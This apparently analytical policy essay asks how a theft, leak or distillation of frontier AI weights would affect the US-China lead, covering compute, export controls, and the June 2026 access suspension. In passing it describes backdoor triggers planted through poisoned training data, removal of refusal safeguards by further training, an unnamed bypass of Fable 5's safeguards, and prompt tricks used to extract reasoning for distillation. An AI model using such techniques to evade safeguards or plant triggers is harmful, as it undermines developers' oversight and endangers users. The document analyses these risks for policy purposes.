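The scenario concerns a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It measures the effect of AI on research with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its methods as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to more compute, so it treats a tenfold multiplier as a fivefold speed-up overall.

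In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace at which the company improves its methods, and decides not to release it. China steals it in February. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about three terabytes from some 25 servers, in pieces small enough to avoid an obvious surge in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours, and OpenBrain notices too late to stop it.

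DeepCent then has to make the model run efficiently on a mixture of chips, many of them inferior. According to a note in *AI 2027*, it manages this within a month or so, partly because Agent-2 is good at that sort of engineering. By August DeepCent has also trained the model further and is two months behind OpenBrain, with a research multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. It is still moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

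After the theft, China's lag falls from six months to two, but by the scenario's numbers China ends up further behind in technology because OpenBrain's research is moving so much faster by then. OpenBrain's multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up its research, was 10 in June, and DeepCent's is 10 in August. At rates between 10 and 25 times normal, OpenBrain improved its methods in those two months by as much as it would have in 20 to 50 months without AI. The six-month gap before the theft, at multipliers of 1.5 to 3, was equivalent to only nine to 18 months of research without AI. The theft still helps China enormously, since without Agent-2 its research would have been much slower while OpenBrain's accelerated.

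The scenario also limits the speed-up. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but it improves its methods only four times as fast as it would without AI. This is partly because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the research, since experiments need compute as well as programmers. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, responds to people who expect such bottlenecks to prevent a rapid acceleration. He argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of the progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. This is a reasonable argument that research can speed up, but it doesn't show that the thief would have an advantage over the victim, who can use the same methods on more chips.

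AI 2027 was published in April 2025, when its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI but gave somewhat later median estimates. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for an AI that could replace the best human programmers by a year and a half. The scenario carefully describes how a theft could matter, but measuring the actual speed-up requires evidence from the companies.

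Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude leads, under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. These ratings call for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Those two findings are more consistent than they seem. If the 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have taken 74% of the usual time, a speed-up of about 1.35. Claude presumably also helps with the work that people lead, so the real figure could be higher. At 1.35, a rival without any such model would fall about four months further behind Anthropic each year, and a rival with a slightly older model of its own would lose less ground. Four months a year is therefore roughly the most that a thief could gain through faster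 research from a model like Claude in 2026. The jump from under 1% to 26% in half a year is more worrying, because if it continues, a model stolen in 2028 could help a thief far more than one stolen today.

### The premise that matters most

The prediction of a lasting loss therefore depends on the fifth premise, that the thief can build on the copy. Without it, the other four premises imply that the old lead returns after a few months. Even a temporary loss could be very damaging in hacking, where a few months are enough to break into many networks. The case for a lasting loss of the overall lead is only moderately strong at present. A thief could train a stolen model further and use it to help with research, but nobody has shown that either would let the thief keep pace with the American company it robbed.

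How much a theft narrows the lead also determines how large a slowdown is worth accepting for security. Aschenbrenner argued that the country should accept a 10% slowdown in its laboratories, because 90% of their speed with the secrets intact was better than losing everything immediately. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, such a slowdown would shorten the lead by a further 1.2 months every year. A stolen snapshot shortens a six-month lead by an average of 1.5 months in the year of the theft and not at all afterwards. From the second year on, the slowdown would therefore reduce the lead more than annual thefts would. Slowing down for security would be worthwhile only if thieves could build on what they took, or if the slowdown were much smaller than 10%.

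Aschenbrenner also wanted security for a reason that applies even if the thief can't keep up. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. Even a stolen snapshot reduces the gap to almost nothing for the first few weeks. If the American company knew about the theft, it would be under the most pressure during those weeks to release its next model before it had finished testing.

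## What would limit a thief who had the weights?

People who doubt that a theft would change much argue that a thief needs more than the weights. It needs chips that can run the model, and software that suits those chips. It also has to decide how far to trust the model's output, and it may have to hide that it has the model. Pukar Hamal, who founded the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to develop a competitive frontier model. But running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than developing one.

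### How many chips one copy needs

The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, so the arithmetic here uses an open-weight model. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the file takes up 1.05 terabytes.

Only 49 billion of those parameters are used to produce any one token. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks with a router that sends each token through a few of them. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the router might pick any of the networks for the next token. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, says all the weights therefore have to be in the chips' memory. To the memory needed for the weights, it adds 5% for overhead, plus working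 space for the text the model is handling.

By that rule, one copy of Large 4 needs about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, plus working space. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is barely enough, while eight of the newer B200s hold 1,536 and leave plenty of room. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) also puts the requirement at one eight-chip server.

Compression further reduces the number of chips needed. In *Mistral Large 4*, Lautier writes that a version using about 4 bits per parameter is 610 gigabytes and runs on four B200s. Still smaller versions would fit on an expensive desktop computer, but nobody has published a measurement of how much ability they lose.

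Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 Nvidia chips for two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Running one copy takes eight chips, so a thief who could never have trained the model might still run it easily.

### What 10,000 chips could do

A thief with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies at eight chips each, or 2,500 copies of the 4-bit version. Their output is harder to estimate, because speed depends on the chips, the software and the length of the texts. Spheron calculated that, for Large 4's predecessor and a smaller model, a customer would have to process at least 350 million tokens a day before renting a cluster became cheaper than paying Mistral by the token. Spheron said this was well beyond what one cluster could process. This is a vendor's rough calculation, and skilled engineers may do better.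 The estimates below assume that each eight-chip server processes 100 million tokens a day, or about 1,200 a second.

On that assumption, 10,000 chips would process 125 billion tokens a day, but models use tokens quickly when they work alone. In a comparison of coding models that Mistral published, the average task took millions of tokens. At 10 million per task, the chips would attempt 12,500 tasks a day. Large 4 scored 48% on that benchmark. If that score is treated as a success rate, the chips would finish about 6,000 tasks a day. If each would have taken a programmer half a day, the chips would do the work of about 3,000 programmers.

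The next table applies the same assumptions to three uses of different sizes.

| Use | Tokens a day | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence unit attempting 100 long hacking tasks a day | 1 billion | 10 | 80 |
| A chat service for 100 million people, at 10,000 tokens each | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| One long task a day for each of 10 million office workers | 100 trillion | 1 million | 8 million |

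The chat service needs a thousand times as many chips as the intelligence unit, and the office workers need a hundred times as many as the chat service. A public service would need more than the table shows because it has to handle the busiest hour of the day, whereas an intelligence unit can queue its work overnight.

A frontier model may be much larger than Large 4, which ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general index, according to Lautier. If a frontier model were five times as large in every respect, each copy would need 40 chips, and 10,000 chips would run 250 copies. The intelligence unit would then need 400 chips, still a small number for a state.

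### The chips China could use

China's total stock of AI chips is uncertain, partly because smuggled chips go unreported. In one criminal case, US prosecutors say three people diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At an assumed $400,000 per eight-chip server, those servers would contain about 50,000 chips. Even if only a tenth of them arrived, that would be more than sixty times as many as the intelligence unit in the table needs. But all 50,000 would be too few for the chat service, and well under 1% of what the office workers need.

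Domestic production is a slower source. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or the equivalent of 40,000 Nvidia chips for every million Nvidia makes. That would run 5,000 copies of Large 4 if the chips had enough memory. Memory may be the harder problem, because Anthropic says China cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. This fast memory sits beside the processor and holds the weights while the model runs. A country short of it would have trouble running large models even with enough processors.

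Using a stolen American model on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be risky. Alibaba and ByteDance can legally train their own models in South-East Asian data centres, but the operators' staff and the local police could get access to a stolen model kept there. A Chinese thief would probably keep it in China, on hardware the state controls.

Chips that run the stolen model can't be used for other work. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that any gap in the supply of American chips severely affects China's AI development. The Chinese government has made the shortage worse by discouraging purchases of chips that the US would allow. It could order a company to hand over a few hundred chips without much harm. But replacing Chinese models with a stolen one across the economy would save few chips, and might require more than the Chinese models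 use if the American model were larger.

Anthropic, the source of these figures, wants tighter export controls. A larger Chinese stock of chips would make the second row of the table more realistic but would hardly affect the first, because China certainly has 80 suitable chips. Export controls can therefore limit how widely China uses a stolen model, but they can't prevent its intelligence services from using one.

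### Software and know-how

A company that gives away a model usually helps people run it. Nvidia lists only its own chips as supported hardware for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4. Mistral offers one version of Large 3 in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that Nvidia designed. Someone who wanted to run this version on Huawei's chips would have to convert the weights and rewrite the most heavily used calculations, and could lose speed or accuracy.

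A thief would start from a worse position, because nobody would have prepared the stolen model for outsiders. The model might not even have run on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic notes that Google and Amazon are making more of their own chips for American frontier developers, and China is unlikely to have many of those. But a thief inside the company's network might take the software as well as the weights, and Chinese engineers have long experience running large models on whatever chips they can get. The scenario *AI 2027* allows about a month for this work. That is a guess, but it is plausible for a strong laboratory. A smaller state would probably need longer.

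To do long tasks, a model also needs tools around it, such as software that lets it run commands and keep track of its progress. Chinese hackers have already built some of these tools for American models. Lohn describes an attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used Anthropic's technology to attack real organisations. The individual techniques were ordinary, but the system could try many of them. If such an attacker used a stolen copy, Anthropic could not see the activity.

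The model's training to refuse harmful requests would not stop a thief for long either. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but Anthropic points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove such safeguards. Removing them requires some further training, which is much easier than building a new model.

#### Training a successor

Stolen designs are not enough to reproduce some technologies. Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. It is difficult to build even with the designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience. He argues that such know-how becomes easier to steal as businesses digitize it. An AI laboratory's staff probably have similar know-how about training runs, such as which failures matter and which data to leave out. The weights contain the result of those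 decisions but little explanation of them, so a thief would also need the laboratory's records.

Mistral's Large 4, however, gives some evidence that further training can improve a model quickly. Mistral released a preview on 6 October and then trained the model for about three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the successes. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The preview score is Mistral's own figure, but the gain is large for three weeks' work. A Chinese laboratory with its own practice tasks could try the same on a stolen model.

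A thief would probably gain less than Mistral did. Mistral knew how it had trained the preview and could continue from there, whereas a finished American model would already have had a great deal of such training. A thief could improve the model in areas its developer had neglected, such as work in Chinese or on Chinese military software, but would have more trouble raising its general ability. A thief could therefore build on the copy to some extent for particular skills, but this wouldn't give it the next American model.

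### Whether the thief could trust the model

A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then do something harmful. Lohn says Chinese officials worry about this, and cites American research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger. An American company could plant a trigger in its weights on purpose, or a foreign agent could have planted one without the company knowing.

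Lohn's testimony also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code with more security flaws when the user said the code was for Tibetans or Uighurs. This could be an unintended side effect of training the model to treat those groups as politically sensitive. CrowdStrike's researchers found the behavior because they could guess what might trigger it.

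An arbitrary trigger is much harder to find by testing. If it consists of three tokens in a row and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible triggers. A server testing 10 million a day would need about 270,000 years to try them all, and 1,250 such servers would need more than two centuries. Someone with the weights can search more efficiently, for instance by studying which inputs produce unusual activity inside the model. That might uncover a trap, but failing to find one does not prove that the model has none.

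A thief has some reasons for confidence that an ordinary customer lacks. The developer uses the same weights for its own work and sells access to them, so a dangerous trap in them could hurt its own customers. Lohn also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party may fear relying on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. The developer could not switch off a stolen copy on Chinese servers, so that worry does not apply to it.

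The remaining doubt matters less where people can check the model's work. A hacker can run the model on an isolated network and test whether an attack program works before using it. An army that let the model choose targets could not test it this way, because a trap might activate only in wartime conditions. Factories and banks fall in between, because they could check only a sample of the code it writes. Distrust would therefore keep a stolen model out of the most sensitive systems, at least for a while, but it would do little to prevent espionage.

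### Whether open use would reveal the theft

If a Chinese company suddenly offered a service that matched an unreleased American model, the American developer would investigate. It could put the same questions to both models and look for shared mistakes and turns of phrase. If it had expected theft, it might also have trained its model to give an odd answer to an obscure question, as a mark of ownership. The thief could train much of this away, but it would not know every mark to look for.

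A mass service would also require thousands of people to maintain it, and any of them might reveal the theft. Exposure could lead to sanctions. In October 2026, the US government imposed them on companies linked to Linwei Ding over documents that contained no model weights. The more widely a thief used the model, the more likely it would be to face a similar response.

A thief could get around part of this by running the stolen model privately, collecting a large number of its answers and training a Chinese model on them. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 servers with a total of 800 chips would produce a trillion tokens in 100 days. The new model could then go on sale under its own name. It would probably be weaker than the original, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a model trained on answers copied from the American company's public service, or from one that resulted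 from good research. The fear of discovery therefore delays open use and lowers the quality of the model used, but doesn't rule out open use.

### Uses that need few copies

These limits matter most for large-scale, public uses. They constrain an intelligence service looking for software flaws less, because it needs few chips, can check its results and already works in secret. There are also many flaws to find. Anthropic says that with access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

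Firefox's makers used the model to fix flaws in their browser, and a thief with the same model could no longer use those flaws against an updated copy. But updates take time to reach people, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited that delay. Lohn notes that some systems are hard to shut down or restart, and that a faulty update occasionally crashes the computers it was supposed to protect. The thief could also search for flaws in programs that nobody was defending with a comparable model.

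The value of the theft would depend on how much better the stolen model was than the tools China already has. Researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos, according to Axios, and the security company Aisle claimed in June that its own system did better on several tests. Open-weight models are also getting good at this work. Mistral's Large 4 scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws, and two rival models in Mistral's own chart scored higher. A stolen frontier model would be most valuable soon after a big jump in ability, before open-weight models caught up.

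With the weights, a thief could also search privately for inputs that make the model leak information or follow a stranger's instructions, and then use those inputs against the American companies and agencies that rely on the same model. The search takes only a few copies of the model, and works even if the thief doesn't trust it for anything else.

#### Encryption

Code-breaking could be an even narrower use of stolen weights. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased model had found a possible attack on lattice cryptography, a family of newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and such machines are still years from use outside laboratories. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence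 in some lattice methods.

Two days later, the NSA warned of a significant threat and told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that the companies' discoveries affected "the security of some cryptography currently in use".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says they address different questions. The joint statement describes the current danger to well-built encryption, whereas the NSA also has to consider messages that must stay secret for decades. Foreign services are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and upgrading the encryption later can't protect messages they have already copied.

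Most of what the companies found is still unknown. Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) report that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, since they referred to several companies and the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. Experts told Geller (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. There is therefore no good reason to assume that someone who stole a frontier model today could use it to read encrypted messages.

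The statements do make such a model more attractive to steal. A few copies could work on mathematical problems for months, and specialists could check any proofs they produced. A successful method might fit on a few pages, and the thief would still have it after the model was out of date. Defenders would also be slow to respond. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, agencies have until 2030 to move their most important systems to new ways of exchanging keys, and until 2035 to finish the transition. CBS News notes that thieves might also take any code-breaking methods the laboratories discover.

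### What would transfer at once

A capable state could probably use stolen weights to improve its hacking within weeks if it had suitable chips, or within a few months if it first had to adapt the model to run on its own chips. It could start using the model for mathematical research and looking for the model's weaknesses just as soon. If the model was unreleased, the state would also learn exactly what it could do.

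The economic gains would come much later, if at all. China would need millions of chips to run the model on long tasks across a large workforce, and its engineers would still have to develop the next model themselves. The armed forces might use the stolen model for planning or programming, where officers can review the results, long before they let it control weapons.

Even with an identical model, China would start out behind the United States because it would have less compute to run it on. If the United States had 11 times China's compute, the estimate Anthropic cites for a future with tighter export controls, it could run about 11 copies for every Chinese one. That advantage would matter a great deal in research, where more copies can run more experiments, but much less in espionage, where a single exploitable flaw can give access to thousands of machines.

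## Would wide public access erode the lead more than a secret theft?

A state that stole a frontier model would have to hide it, which would limit how widely the state could use it. If the same weights leaked to the public, Chinese cloud companies could openly sell access to the model, and Chinese laboratories could publish their improvements to it. But American companies and software makers would have the weights too, and everyone would know about the leak almost at once.

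A public leak would probably reduce the overall American lead more than a secret theft, because China could use and improve a leaked model openly. A secret theft would be more useful for espionage, since the targets wouldn't know that the thief had the model.

### What each party would gain or lose

The table assumes an unreleased American model that is good at hacking, with China as the thief in the case of a theft.

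| Party | Secret theft by China | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | Loses few sales at first, and may not know about the theft | Has to compete with free copies of its own product |
| US government | May overestimate the American lead | Knows about the loss and can respond |
| China | Gets a private tool for espionage and research | Gets a model it can use openly, as can everyone else |
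| US allies | Face a stronger attacker without knowing it | Face more attackers, but can use the model for defence |
| Smaller states | Gain nothing, and may become targets | Get a model they could never have trained |
| Criminals | Gain nothing unless the thief shares or loses the copy | Get a model whose safeguards they can remove |

A secret theft could cause the US government to overestimate its lead, because estimates compare released models and would miss a stolen copy in an intelligence service's data centre. For example, American companies that believe they are six months ahead might stop training for three months to work on safety, expecting to resume with a three-month lead. If China had stolen their newest model the day before the pause, the two countries would be level throughout it. After a public leak, the companies would know they had lost their lead before deciding whether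 to pause.

China's gain would depend largely on whether it could improve the copied model, since otherwise the US would soon regain its lead. A secret programme could give the weights only to engineers it trusted. After a leak, every Chinese laboratory and university could experiment with them and adopt whatever worked, which would make improvements more likely. American developers could study the weights too, which might speed up their work, but some would already have models nearly as good.

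A leak would also favour attackers more than a deliberate release would. Open-weight models are published with a licence, but leaked weights have none, so a bank or hospital that ran them would risk a lawsuit. That risk wouldn't worry criminals, and a gang could run a model the size of Mistral Large 4 on one rented eight-chip server. The developer could help defenders by licensing the leaked model to everyone, but it might be slow to give up the revenue.

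ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which a Chinese company releases the weights of a model that finds unknown software flaws as well as Mythos does. In the scenario, security specialists rush to warn officials in both countries, while businesses that want a good, cheap model are relieved to have one. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, something close to this happened in the autumn of 2026. A leaked American model would probably get the same mixed reception.

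### What followed the LLaMA leak

People who want to keep weights closed argue that a rival who can download a model saves the cost of training it, can retrain it for uses the developer forbids, and can't be cut off later. The history of Meta's Llama models supports most of this, although rivals gained less than the argument implies.

LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023. Within about two weeks, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had trained that version to follow instructions for less than $600. In July Meta released its successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recalls a Google memo, leaked the same year, that said AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental prevented one from overtaking another.

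The United States still kept a long lead after the LLaMA leak. OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month, and no Chinese model passed it for 14 months. LLaMA was much weaker than GPT-4, so it gave Chinese developers only a starting point and some practice. A leak of a model as good as GPT-4 would have threatened the lead far more.

Chinese developers did build on Llama. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the start-up 01.AI used designs close to Llama's for early models in 2023, but they trained their own weights. Meta had already described the design in a research paper, so they didn't need the leak to use it. The Chinese companies have since developed their own designs, and Lohn says American companies have lost the lead in open models to Chinese ones. American openness probably saved Chinese developers some months of work early on, but it can't explain how they got ahead of Meta.

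The best-known military use came to light in November 2024, when Reuters reported on a Chinese research paper about a tool called ChatBIT. Two of the three institutions behind it belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' leading research body. The researchers had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions and process intelligence. They claimed that it did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't say how they had measured this or whether the armed forces were using it.

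Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese armed forces unauthorised, but it could not prevent such use. However, ChatBIT is weak evidence that Llama gave China much military advantage. The researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta executive called a drop in the ocean, and their base model was well behind the frontier. The Chinese armed forces now have much better Chinese models. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta made Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors, so the United States would also get some military use from it.

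### The case for giving weights away

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden had ordered a review, which the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published that July. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

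The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that this potential gave them geostrategic value. The plan left the decision to release a model to its developer but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

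The reasoning is that people build tools and businesses around the models they can get. A start-up that has spent a year adapting its product to one family of models is reluctant to switch, and may later buy chips, cloud services or a better model from the same country. On this view, an American company that keeps its weights closed leaves those users to Chinese competitors.

According to Gordon (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro in June 2026, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. Lohn argues that such cheap alternatives undercut American AI services and reduce the leverage the US would otherwise have as the world's technology supplier.

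China gains less leverage of its own from the spread of its downloadable models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, although Beijing could withhold later versions. A leaked American model might even take users away from Chinese ones. An Indonesian ministry, for example, might run the leaked model instead of GLM-5.3 if it could accept the legal risk. But the American developer would earn nothing from that ministry, and Washington would have no more control over it than Beijing would have had if the ministry had chosen GLM-5.3.

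In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models started a lobbying fight. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies that argued for basing safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, whether or not its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement saying that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The leading developers of closed models did not sign it at first, and two of them were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while free models take customers from companies that sell access to closed ones.

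### The withdrawn control on weights

The United States has also tried to control where closed weights could go. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the weights of advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, under export control for the first time. The same rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under an arms embargo had almost none, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import.

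The AI Diffusion rule exempted open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a rival could download the better open model instead. So if open models had kept improving, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

Countries in the middle tier, including some American allies, disliked the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The administration did not replace the rule's control on model weights.

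The rule required licences for exports, which would not have directly stopped a thief. It might have helped indirectly, because it set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier places abroad. Without it, the companies and their customers were largely responsible for protecting those copies.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic has tried a narrower control, giving Claude Mythos Preview first to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the group had grown to about 200 organisations, including the US government, by June 2026.

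The advantage lasts only until somebody else builds, steals or releases a similar model, and defenders have had trouble using the time. Lohn says some software maintainers have stopped paying outsiders to report flaws, because AI was already producing more reports than they could handle. Anthropic had not released its full list of flaws, partly because there were so many.

Restricted access also benefits people outside the United States. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that when a Glasswing partner fixes a widely used program, Chinese users of that program get the fix as well. It adds that China may come to see its home-grown software as a weakness. Beijing has promoted such software to protect itself from American sanctions, but the Glasswing partners have little reason to check it for flaws. A public leak would end the partners' head start, but it would also let Chinese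 software makers and other defenders outside the programme test their own products.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two were the same model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it cut everyone off because it couldn't quickly check users' nationalities.

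The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

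Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security first, writing that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Others suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

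The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreigner. The department had advised companies for years that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

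On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

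The order has had effects beyond Anthropic. On 26 June another developer announced that it was initially limiting its newest models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Tech Policy Press calls this a de facto licensing regime, in which the US decides which models go to the public and which go only to approved users.

The suspension gave the American lead limited protection. It stopped foreigners from using the models for hacking and from copying their abilities by distillation, but it did not make the weights harder to steal. If China already had a stolen copy, the suspension would have cut off foreign cyber defenders while China kept its access. Writing for Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026)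 similarly predicts that countries will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers instead.

### Allies that Washington can cut off

European politicians treated the suspension as a warning about their dependence on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) includes similar comments from the Netherlands and from rival French parties. Some of these politicians were campaigning, but people who rarely agree drew much the same conclusion.

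At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron discussed with other leaders and technology executives how countries could get the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Such an arrangement would restore access, but Washington would decide who could be trusted.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to civilians in a crisis, and that possibility alone helped persuade Europe, a longtime ally, to build its own system, Galileo. A European frontier model would be harder to build than Galileo because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and training costs keep rising. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths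 of those partners are American.

A smaller country can still get some protection. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that for tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps the low hundreds of millions, a government could run open-weight models on its own machines for its most sensitive work. They advise keeping copies of lawfully obtained weights in case a government later restricts downloads. The models would usually be somewhat behind the frontier, but much routine defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, doesn't need the best model.

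The Tokyo company Sakana AI advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" from its Fugu Ultra system, which switches between publicly available models, according to Axios. Switching between models would help if Washington blocked one American model, but less if it blocked all of them, because Sakana relies on American laboratories' work to reach the frontier.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of losing access may turn to Chinese AI. CEPA, an American think tank, makes much the same argument and points out that no country can suddenly ban an open model everywhere. The 18-day suspension was probably too short to move many customers by itself, since large organisations need longer than that to change suppliers, but a second one would make the warning much more convincing.

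Limits on access could also turn a leak into a dispute between allies. If the weights of a leading American model became public, an allied government could have a frontier model that Washington could not switch off. Washington would probably ask the ally to delete its copies, and after June 2026 the ally might well refuse.

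## What does copying by distillation show about the lead?

No theft of a leading developer's weights has come to light, so the closest evidence on whether copying narrows the American lead comes from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. American companies say Chinese laboratories have done this on a large scale. The lead is still six to nine months on the stricter tests, so distillation has not eliminated it. But the lead might be longer without distillation, and researchers disagree about how much longer.

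### From answers to training data

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The rival collects the teacher's answers to many questions, then shows the student each question and has it predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. Whenever the student gives a low probability to the teacher's actual token, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

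The rival chooses the questions, so it can concentrate on the skills it wants. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes other ways to use a teacher. A rival can ask for step-by-step reasoning, which teaches the student more than the answer alone. It can use the teacher to find errors and duplicates in training data that the rival already owns. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which helps when success is hard to check, such as when the student has rewritten a large program in another language.

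American developers try to keep their models' reasoning private. Google usually shows Gemini's users only a summary of it, and distillers look for ways to get the original. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the original reasoning are very hard to train on. He doubts that distillation explains much of China's recent progress.

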